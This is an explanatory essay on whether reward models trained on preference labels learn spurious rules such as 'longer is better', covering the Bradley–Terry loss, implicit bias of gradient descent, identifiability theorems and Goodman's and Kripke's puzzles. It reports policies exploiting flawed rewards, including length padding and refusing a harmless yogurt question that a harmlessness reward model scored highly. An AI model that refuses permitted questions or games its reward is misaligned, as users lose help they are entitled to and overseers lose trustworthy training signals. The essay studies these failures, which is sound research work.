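# Whether reward models that fit every preference label learn absurd or spurious rules

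## How a reward model is trained on preference labels

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an output, usually a piece of text. Developers train it to predict which of two outputs a person prefers, then use its scores to train or steer another model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it when nobody can specify in advance what makes an output good. For example, no program can check whether an explanation is helpful, but a person who sees two explanations can usually pick the more helpful one.

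People judge only a small sample of outputs, but the network scores all of them. Suppose that in some dataset the preferred answer is always the longer one, because the judges chose answers that were more accurate and complete, and those took more words. A network that only counted words would reproduce every one of their choices. Does a reward model that fits all its labels score answers by what the judges cared about, or by something like word count? Could the labels ever determine which?

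The claim that "longer is better" agrees with the labels is fairly weak. Two further claims are that training tends to produce a network that scores by length, and that such a network does harm once somebody optimises a language model against it. Each of the three needs its own evidence.

### From a choice to a score

To produce a preference label, one or more language models write two answers to a prompt, and a judge picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source. The judge preferred the second answer.

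The label contains only that choice. The winning answer was correct, but it was also a full sentence, more cautious, and about thirty words longer, and the label doesn't show which of these mattered. Some developers ask judges how strongly they prefer the winner, but according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to discard that information and keep only the winner and the loser. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes labels that come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

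To build a reward model, developers usually start from a pretrained language model, called the base model. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small "head". The network represents the prompt and answer internally as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the head computes a weighted sum of these numbers. That sum is the score, written r. Training adjusts the weights in the head and usually those in the base model too.

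A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give about 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the amount differs between prompts. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

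Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the labels. For one labelled pair it is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.31 if the network gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, and about 1.31 if the scores are reversed. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down.

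If every preferred answer in the dataset is longer, a reward model that gives c points per word ranks every pair correctly. The scores in each pair differ by at least c, so the same formula gives a loss of at most log(1 + e^(−c)) per pair, which approaches zero as c grows. The labels affect training only through this loss, which therefore does not favour the judges' actual standard over word count. If training does avoid the word counter, it must be because of the architecture, the optimiser, or whatever the base model learned in pretraining. Researchers call these influences inductive bias.

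### How developers use the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers then fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert reports that successful versions generate 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

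In reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Training then aims to maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. Zhao derives the exact optimum, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation towards high scores. If two answers start out equally likely and score 2 and 1, the policy ends up choosing the first about 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 98% of the time when β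 is 0.25.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested scoring answers by length alone on three datasets: web question answering, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and general dialogue. The first test sampled eight answers and kept the longest. Simulated judges preferred these to ordinary answers from the same model 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, a clear improvement on only one dataset. The second test used reinforcement learning with a reward for approaching a target length, set above the model's usual one. That policy won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, while policies trained on learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

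The judges in this experiment were language models and may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because on two of the datasets the length-trained policy beat the longest-of-eight answers while writing shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty accounts for much of the improvement, because it discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with actual description. Without the penalty, the win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. Evidently, a rule that nobody would defend as a standard of quality can improve outputs for a while if developers optimise against it gently.

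### Fit, held-out accuracy and unfamiliar outputs

Fit is the share of training labels that the reward model's scores reproduce. A network can reach a high fit by memorising pairs, so developers also measure its agreement with labels kept out of training, which is called held-out accuracy. This catches memorisation, but it can miss spurious rules because the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels. If longer answers win every comparison in a dataset, a reward model that only counts words will have perfect held-out accuracy.

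Developers want to know whether a reward model's scores are right for outputs unlike the labelled ones. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways a test pair can differ from the training data. It can use the training prompts with new answers from the same language models, new prompts with answers from those models, the training prompts with answers from models that contributed no training data, or new prompts with answers from such models. An ordinary held-out set covers the first two cases. A reward model could do well on both and still misjudge a new model's answers, for example because that model pads them in a way the earlier ones did not.

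Such a change in the kind of outputs being scored is a distribution shift. Some shifts have outside causes, as when a product gains a new group of users. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) simulates an outside shift by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing how well they pick the best of four answers from another. RLHF also causes a shift itself, because the labels cover answers that the old policy wrote, and optimisation then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the accuracy that matters after training is weighted by the exponential of the reward, and it can be very different from average accuracy.

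*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high held-out accuracy need not carry over to the trained policy, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the reference policy writes a bizarre type of answer once in a million tries, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above everything else. A held-out set of ten thousand pairs would almost certainly not contain one. By Zhao's formula, the optimised policy writes it about 2% of the time with β at 1, and almost always with β at 0.5. Real training only approximates this optimum and may never come across so rare an answer.

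### Intended, implied, spurious and absurd rules

The intended rule is the standard the developers wanted the labels to convey. For the question about South Africa, it might be "prefer the answer that leaves the user better informed".

The implied rule, which is what training actually produces, is the reward model's scores over all possible outputs, judged and unjudged, treated as a standard of what is better. In early 2024, the Interconnects newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment* tested a publicly available reward model on one sentence, adding a few words at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. The unfinished "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.377, but the full question, ending in "like?", scored 1.298. Presumably nobody had ever labelled such fragments, yet the model still ranked them, and the post found no clear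 reason for the order.

"Rule" here means only a pattern of scores. A reward model follows the rule "longer is better" if its scores go up with length. The network doesn't need to contain a length counter or a statement of the rule, and two networks that work differently inside follow the same rule if they give the same scores.

A spurious rule is an implied rule that relies on a feature that was correlated with the preferred outputs but did not make them better. Length is the standard example, though an imperfect one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often do favour detailed answers and that users sometimes ask for them. A reward model that favours longer answers is therefore partly right when readers want the detail. Its rule is spurious to the extent that it would still favour an answer made longer by sentences that add nothing.

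An absurd rule is one that gives verdicts the judges would immediately reject on some cases they haven't judged. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports an example from training policies on separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness carried most of the weight, the policies refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the harmlessness reward model gave those refusals high scores. A second reward model, which wasn't used in the training, gave them low scores. A reward model that measures only harm might reasonably score a refusal and a harmless answer equally, but this one scored the refusal higher. This may have happened because a refusal is the better answer to a dangerous request, so a network that scores refusals highly everywhere will agree with the labels on all such requests.

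A rule can be both spurious and absurd. "Longer is better" is spurious because it relies on length, and absurd because it ranks ten thousand repetitions of "the" above any normal answer. A rule can also be absurd without being spurious, as it would be if it matched the intended rule on every English prompt but reversed it on Welsh prompts.

### Noisy labels and mistaken labels

Real preference labels are much less tidy than those in the opening example. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer was preferred in only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. Labels also contradict one another. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes human preferences as noisy, often ambiguous and sometimes in conflict. If two judges disagree about the same pair, no set of scores can agree with both. Cycles also make a perfect fit impossible. If the labels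 put A above B, B above C and C above A, r(A) would have to be greater than itself. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes dropping the single score for this reason. Developers don't usually aim for a perfect fit anyway. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

Perfect fit is an idealisation. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) assumes a reward model that matches the true reward on all its training data, then discusses how it goes wrong elsewhere. The reason to assume a perfect fit is that it makes the labels as strict a test as possible. Any rule that agrees with all the labels also passes the weaker test of agreeing with 70% of them. So if bad rules survive a perfect fit to clean and consistent labels, they also survive when the labels are noisy and the fit is imperfect.

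Assuming clean labels also separates this problem from one in which the labels are wrong. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take length as a sign of quality. If they do, some of their labels favour the worse answer, a reward model that reproduces those labels has learned correctly from its data, and the remedy is more careful judging. In the opening example, the judges always preferred the better answer, which happened to be longer. The two situations can look identical in the data, because long answers win in both, but more careful judging would change the labels only in the first. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the second as a fundamental difficulty: reward models can generalise badly from correct labels, and more than one reward function may fit even an infinite amount of feedback.

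## What preference labels leave mathematically open

Suppose every label is correct, no two labels conflict, and the reward model reproduces all of them. The labels still place almost no constraint on its scores for outputs they don't cover, and a short proof shows why.

### Infinitely many scoring functions fit the same labels

Suppose the preference labels for a finite set of answers to one prompt each have the form "A is better than B". The labels contain a cycle if some chain of answers, each of which beat the next, ends where it began. If there is no cycle, at least one answer beat nothing. A walk that starts at any answer and keeps moving from winner to loser can't revisit an answer, because that would complete a cycle. Since there are finitely many answers, the walk must stop, and it can only stop at an answer that beat nothing.

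If the labels contain no cycle, at least one answer beats none of the others. We give that answer a score of 1 and remove it from the list. The remaining labels still contain no cycle, so one of the remaining answers beats none of the others. We give it a score of 2, remove it, and repeat, raising the score by 1 each time, until every answer has a score. Each answer is removed only after all the answers it beat, so it scores higher than they do, and the scores reproduce every label.

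If a reward model fits every preference label, doubling its scores, or squaring them if they are all positive, gives another perfect fit, so there are infinitely many perfect fits. That alone would do little damage, because the answers stay in the same order. The bigger problem is that the labels don't constrain the score of an answer nobody judged. That score could be minus a thousand, or higher than the score of every answer the judges liked, and the model would still fit every label.

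Even when judges have compared every answer with another, the labels can leave open how some answers rank against each other. If judges compare twenty answers to a prompt in ten separate pairs, 20!/2^10 orderings, about 2.4 quadrillion, fit all ten labels.

A cycle, by contrast, rules out a perfect fit. If three labels prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, scores can match at most two of them. But the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the trained network would give each response a 50% chance of being preferred in each comparison.

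The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke made related arguments about finite evidence. The version for reward models has an obvious weakness because its proof allows any scoring function. A real network uses the same weights for every answer, so it can't set the score of each unjudged answer separately. A more limited set of functions might leave no room for bad rules, so the next example limits them to two features.

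### An example with quality and length

Zhao describes a medical prompt for which a judge prefers the more cautious of two answers. The label doesn't determine how much the judge values caution relative to brevity, or how the judge would compare two longer answers.

Suppose a reward model has access to only two facts about an answer, its quality in points and its length in words, and computes

score = a × quality + b × length.

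The developers want a = 1 and b = 0. They have three labels. The preferred answer is 1 point better and 100 words longer in the first pair, 2 points better and 150 words longer in the second, and 1 point better and 50 words longer in the third.

With a fixed at 1, fitting the labels requires 1 + 100b, 2 + 150b and 1 + 50b all to be positive. Any b above −0.01 satisfies this, so b can be slightly negative or arbitrarily large. If a can vary too, setting a = 0 with any positive b gives the pure word counter. Setting a = −1 and b = 0.03 gives a reward model that penalizes quality but still ranks all three pairs correctly, with gaps of 2, 2.5 and 0.5.

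A fourth label, where the preferred answer is 1 point better and 50 words shorter, excludes the word counter and every rule that penalises quality. But with a = 1, every b between −0.01 and 0.02 still fits all four labels. If b = 0.01, an answer that is 1 point worse and 300 words longer scores 2 points higher, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a judge would choose it 88% of the time.

More labels of this kind narrow the range but never close it. If the judges care only about quality, each preferred answer is better by some positive amount q. When it is also L words shorter, its label requires b to be less than q/L. That may be a very small number, but it is never zero, so some positive b always survives. (A recorded tie would do more. If judges rated two answers of equal quality and different length as equally good, b would have to be exactly 0.)

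A positive b that fits the labels can rank the worse answer higher only when that answer has more extra words per lost point of quality than in any labeled comparison. The fourth label, for example, guarantees that one point of quality outweighs 50 extra words, but not 51. An ordinary held-out set might contain few comparisons beyond that limit, but a policy rewarded for length will tend to produce them.

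### How training picks one rule

There is a theorem about which b training produces when the model is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is here. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied gradient descent on the logistic loss, the loss used for reward models, when the data are linearly separable. Here, that means some choice of weights ranks every pair correctly. Their Theorem 3 shows that, for small enough steps and any starting point, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights (by a² + b²) that give every pair a score gap of at least 1.

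Late in training, the loss on a pair is roughly e^(−gap). Pairs with narrow gaps therefore account for nearly all the remaining loss, and gradient descent keeps widening those gaps.

Among the first three labels, the third pair has the narrowest gap. The smallest weights that raise this gap to 1 are a = 1/2501 for quality and b = 50/2501 for word count. Word count therefore has 50 times the weight of quality, so the reward depends almost entirely on length, and one extra word outweighs 49 points of quality.

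But if the developers had recorded length in hundreds of words, the third difference would be (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 50). The maximum-margin solution would then give half a point per hundred words, or 0.005 per word, and an answer one point worse would have to be more than 200 words longer to win. The change of unit reduces b by a factor of 10,000, even though the answers, judges, labels and algorithm are the same.

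With the fourth label, the solution is b = 0 in either unit. The third and fourth pairs require a + 50b and a − 50b both to be at least 1, so a must be at least 1, and the smallest weights that meet both requirements give length zero weight.

The solution also depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues point out that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends instead toward the solution with the smallest |a| + |b|. In the example, this gives even more extreme results.

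| Labels | Length recorded in | Gradient descent: points per word, with a = 1 | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | words | 50 | length only |
| First three | hundreds of words | 0.005 | quality only |
| All four | either | 0 | quality only |

The labels permit the bad rule, and the training procedure decides whether the reward model ends up with it.

These are limits, and training approaches them very slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Developers who train for a single pass through the data will stop long before that, so the model they get depends on the path training took. If a model trains on all four labels, with length measured in words, its first step from zero weights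 is proportional to the sum of the four differences, which is 5 quality points and 250 words. That step gives a word 50 times the weight of a quality point, even though length has no weight in the limit. A model stopped there would rank the fourth pair wrongly.

The theorem applies directly to a real reward model if developers freeze the base model and train only the head, because the head computes a weighted sum of fixed numbers. For networks trained throughout, *Position* (2026) summarises an extension by Lyu and Li to "homogeneous" networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Transformers don't quite meet that description, and Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. So nobody can use the theorem to calculate how much a deployed reward model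 favours length. A real network does have something like a choice of units, though, in how strongly the base model's internal numbers vary with length compared with quality, which depends on pretraining.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Preferences can determine a reward if the data are ideal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what unlimited data of several kinds would leave undetermined about the reward.

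In their setting, an agent takes an action at each step and moves from its current state to a new one, with probabilities set by the environment. The reward for this transition can depend on the current state, the action and the new state. The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, with each reward after the first multiplied by one more factor of γ, a number below 1, than the reward before it. Judges compare sequences by their returns.

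Skalse and colleagues describe what data leave open with an invariance partition, which groups reward functions together if they would generate exactly the same data. Even unlimited data can only narrow down the true reward function to its group. Each use of a reward function also has a partition. For example, if the use is finding an optimal policy, two reward functions belong together if the same policies are optimal under both. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every group in the data's partition lies inside a single group in that use's partition.

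Theorem 3.8 covers noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, meaning finite sequences that start anywhere. The noise has the Bradley–Terry form, with returns in place of scores and a known constant for how reliable the judges are. Unlimited comparisons then determine the reward of every transition except those that can never happen. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the constant is 1 and judges choose the transition with probability p, its reward must be log(p/(1 − p)), so a transition chosen 73% of the time has a reward of about 1.

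In Theorem 3.9, the judges compare only complete trajectories that begin in the environment's starting states. Their comparisons do not determine the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. They also cannot detect potential shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ, with the same value k for all starting states, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward of every transition. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel except for −k, so every return changes by the same amount. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so this ambiguity is harmless for finding good behaviour.

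In Theorem 3.10 the judges make no mistakes and always choose the fragment with the higher return. Surprisingly, their choices reveal less about the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or changing the rewards of impossible transitions never affects these comparisons. In some environments the comparisons also leave open other transformations, but only ones that preserve the order of the rewards and keep zero at zero. But in one environment that Skalse and colleagues construct, two actions have rewards 1 and 1 + γ, so taking the first action twice is exactly as good as taking the second once. That tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards, and only the overall scale remains free.

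Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, which show only which option is better. If a judge picks the better option 73% of the time, we can use that rate to infer how much better it is. The labels in the quality-and-length example had no errors, so the loss keeps falling as the scores grow, and the size of the final score gaps depends on when training stops.

The missing reward sizes matter for some uses but not others. Best-of-n selection needs only the order of the answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also needs the gaps between their rewards, because these determine how far the policy shifts towards one answer over another. Sizes also matter for gambles. An even chance of 0 or 3 is worth 1.5 on average, which is more than a certain 1. If a reward function assigns 1.5 to the outcome worth 3, the outcomes are still in the right order, but the gamble's average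 falls to 0.75, which is less than the certain 1.

For a chatbot, one can treat a whole answer as a single step. Suppose judges compared every possible pair of answers to a prompt infinitely many times, and their errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Each difference r(A) − r(B) would then equal log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of judgements that favour A, leaving only a constant for each prompt undetermined. If the judges valued quality alone, their labels would rule out both the word counter and b = 0.01. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* correctly notes that several reward functions can fit even infinite feedback, but under these conditions they would all rank the answers to any given prompt identically.

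### Harmless and harmful freedom

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt is harmless in ordinary RLHF, even if the constant differs between prompts. Best-of-n compares answers to one prompt, so the constant cancels. In the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the constant multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which disappears when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The constant would matter if developers compared raw scores across prompts, for instance to keep only the training examples that score above 5. Multiplying all scores by a positive number is nearly as harmless, because doubling them has the same effect as halving the KL penalty's coefficient β, which developers tune anyway.

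Preference labels leave room for harmful rules when the ideal conditions fail, and all of them fail in practice. The most obvious failure is coverage, because judges see a tiny fraction of possible answers and don't see the same pair often enough to measure large differences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 times if the reward gap is 10, and once in 163,000 times if it is 12. Telling those gaps apart directly would take hundreds of thousands of judgements of a single pair. Developers can instead pool judgements across different pairs, but then the result depends on how the network generalises from one pair to another, which is inductive bias again.

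The assumed form of the noise can also be wrong. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on its exact form, and that people rarely match such models. For example, the true gap in reward between the two answers might be 1 for each of two prompts. Careful judges pick the better answer to the first prompt 88% of the time, while hurried judges do so for the second 62% of the time. A reward model that assumes all judges are equally reliable will infer gaps of about 2 and 0.5, because it treats the difference in the judges' care as a difference in how much the better answer matters. Even unlimited data from the same judges would not correct this error.

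Theorem 4.2 shows that a reward function that looks perfect in one environment can be arbitrarily wrong in another that differs only slightly. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and each is truly worth 1. A reward function that assigns −49 to X and 51 to Y has the same average. Expert demonstrations can't distinguish it from the true reward function, because the expert's choices depend only on averages. If the probability of X rises to 0.6, the true average is still 1, but the average under the wrong function is −9. Other values for X and Y can produce any average under the new probabilities, and they can be chosen separately for each state and action whose probabilities have changed.

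This result holds only if the reward depends on an action's outcome, not just on the state and the action. It also doesn't apply to the comparisons in Theorem 3.8, because judges there see whether X or Y happened, and their choices reveal the value of each. Those comparisons still don't determine the reward for transitions that were impossible during training, and a new environment may make some of them possible. An assistant that gets a web browser after its developers have collected labels on plain conversations is in roughly this position. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

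Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example of how a gap in coverage leads to harm. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward gives 60% weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious score.

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
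| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the reward looks good, and its correlation with true acceptability is about 0.88. If judges always choose the more acceptable answer, the reward matches their choices on 92% of the pairs of different answers this model would produce. It can even fit a dataset perfectly, because twenty random pairs have a 45% chance of not including the third answer.

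The average acceptability of the model's answers starts at 0.743. Under the optimal policy with a KL penalty, it first rises as β falls, to 0.82 at β = 0.1 and about 0.86 at β = 0.035. As β falls further, the policy shifts more probability to the third answer, and the average drops to 0.78 at β = 0.01 and 0.55 at β = 0.005, approaching 0.4 as β goes to zero. Below roughly β = 0.008, the optimised model is worse than the starting model.

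Gans chose these numbers to make the point, so they aren't evidence of how often real reward models behave like this. The example does show that high accuracy, a perfect fit to a small sample and early gains from optimisation don't rule out eventual harm. A single label comparing the third answer with either of the others would have helped.

### Whether a preference for simple rules is enough

Neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning they tend to learn simple functions. This gives some reason to think a reward model won't learn most of these bad rules, because they involve contrived exceptions for cases it hasn't seen. For example, a rule that follows the intended standard in English and reverses it in Welsh needs everything the intended rule needs, plus a language detector and a switch. If simplicity decides between them, the model will learn the intended rule.

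The trouble is that counting words is simpler than judging quality. In that comparison, simplicity favours the spurious rule.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Shah and colleagues, who trained networks on images made by joining two pictures. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict every label. The trained networks used only the digit, which was easier to learn, and replacing the vehicle made no difference to their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and combining several networks all failed to change this. Since the vehicle fitted the labels exactly as well, nothing in the data made the digit the right answer.

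In a similar task with ten classes, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that a network with the standard ReLU activation function also relied on the digits alone, and did no better than chance when tested on the other half. This outcome isn't inevitable, since other activation functions could steer learning towards particular features, though they didn't eliminate shortcuts completely.

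LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a network can learn a simple feature instead of the true rule even when some training examples contradict that feature. Each input in their setup is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two values differ (XOR), while the third value agrees with the label most of the time. They trained a two-layer network on the logistic loss, with enough examples to learn XOR if the third value had been uninformative. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the network follows the third value instead. As d grows, its accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third value agrees with the label and to 0 on examples where it doesn't.

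The mechanism resembles the first step in the quality-and-length example. The shortcut can be read from one value, so its weight grows exponentially fast at the start. Most examples then have a wide margin and a small loss, so little gradient remains for learning anything else. The theorem requires an extremely strong correlation, with the share of exceptions shrinking to zero as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when that share stays constant, the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the shortcut.

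So exceptions can help if there are enough of them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about how many are needed by treating learning as compression. A rule's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to record the labels given its predictions. Only the second part grows with the data. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 1,100, but the shortcut's errors add half a bit per label. The intended rule has the shorter total length after 2,000 labels. In tests on handwritten digits whose colours were correlated with the labels, networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts.

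If the shortcut fits every label as perfectly as the intended rule does, more labels that both rules fit give the intended rule no advantage. A million more pairs in which the better answer is also longer would not help, but pairs on which the two rules disagree, like the fourth label, would. More data can even make things worse, because Marty and colleagues find that a very large dataset can favour learning a complicated rule that works only in the training environments. With preference labels, for example, a reward model might learn to identify which language model wrote an answer and score it by that model's usual record. Simplicity bias protects against this by delaying when the complicated rule is learned.

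The choice of optimiser also affects which feature a model relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that tends to learn several features at once, on classifying digits in images that also contained a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD mainly learned that. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then mainly learned the pixel. Brightening the pixel makes that feature's values larger, much as recording length in words instead of hundreds of words does.

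Whether a rule is simple therefore depends on the network, how it is trained and how its inputs are represented. Most of the networks in these studies started from random weights, and such networks learn to recognize a digit more easily than a truck. A reward model starts from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so it may already represent the difference between a good explanation and a padded one about as clearly as it represents length.

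## Philosophical accounts of how judgments relate to rules

Decades before reward models existed, philosophers asked how a finite number of cases could support one general rule over others that fit the same cases. Most of their answers help rule out contrived rules but do little to rule out simple spurious ones, such as scoring responses by word count. The most useful idea for reward models comes from the moral philosopher Norman Daniels, who argued that a principle needs some support besides the judgments it fits.

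### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set out what he called the new riddle of induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. This seems to support the generalisation that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented a rival predicate, "grue". To define it we pick a future date, say the start of 2040. A thing is grue if somebody examines it before 2040 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2040 and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so all of them are grue as well. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two generalisations disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before 2040. (No emerald has to change colour for the grue hypothesis to be true. The ones we haven't got to by then just have to be blue.)

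Whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on which words the speaker started with, much as the learned weight on length depended on the developers' choice of unit. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a date and "green" needs none. He added the word "bleen", which covers things that are blue if someone examines them before 2040 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2040, and bleen otherwise", so for that person "green" is the word that needs a date. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right form, and that the wrong categories spoil it even if its conclusion happens to be true.

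The rule that reverses the intended standard in Welsh has the same structure, if all the labels concern English answers.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke published a similar puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, restates it for someone who has so far added only numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic then says that the answer should have been 5, because by "+" the person has always meant a function called quus:

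x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done agrees with both functions. The person's intention to keep applying the same function as before doesn't settle the dispute, which is about which function that was. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's point that in the past he gave himself "only a finite number of examples".

The two puzzles look alike, but Goodman's is about which generalisation the observed cases support, while Kripke's is about what makes it true that the person was following one rule and not the other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic grants that the person remembers everything and calculates perfectly, but claims that a complete record of the person's past, thoughts included, would still fit both functions. Kripke himself used "grue" to mark the contrast,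 in a passage quoted in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993). Goodman asks why we shouldn't predict that grass will go on being grue. Kripke asks how I know that I didn't mean grue by "green" all along, in which case I should now call the sky "green". *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds the claim of novelty strange, because Kripke's own analogies with Goodman and others come close to identities. The questions do differ in one respect, though. Examining a new emerald in 2041 would reveal its colour without any theory of induction, but no similar discovery would show what a person meant last year.

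For a reward model, Goodman's question is about how training gets from a finite set of labels to scores for all other texts. Kripke's question is easy to answer for the network, because the implied rule is the set of scores the network gives, and we can find any text's score by running the network on it.

The question is much harder for the people who gave the labels. A judge who preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa was perhaps applying "prefer the answer that leaves the user better informed". But "prefer the correct answer, unless it comes with a warning longer than two sentences" would lead to the same choice, and the judge may never have considered a long warning. If nothing about the judge or the developers settles such cases, the intended rule has gaps, and no reward model could be right or wrong about the cases it leaves open. The word counter is still wrong, since any judge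 would reject ten thousand repetitions of "the". But some disagreements between a reward model and its developers may concern questions the developers had never decided.

### Entrenchment, naturalness and simplicity

Goodman's own answer to the riddle was entrenchment, meaning how often people have used a predicate in predictions. People have made many predictions, successful and unsuccessful, using "green" and other words for the same things, but hardly any using "grue". When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman says to prefer the one whose predicates are better entrenched. New scientific terms have no such record, but they can inherit some entrenchment from related older terms.

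Entrenchment is quite a good description of what people do. It's less clear why it should be a guide to the truth, since it would support the opposite predictions in a community that had long used "grue". Something like entrenchment may well operate in reward models, though. A base model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it has learned much more about distinctions that people regularly draw than about ones nobody draws. That would make a reward model less likely to learn the Welsh reversal, but not less likely to learn a rule based on word count, because people regularly distinguish long answers from short ones, just as they distinguish good from bad.

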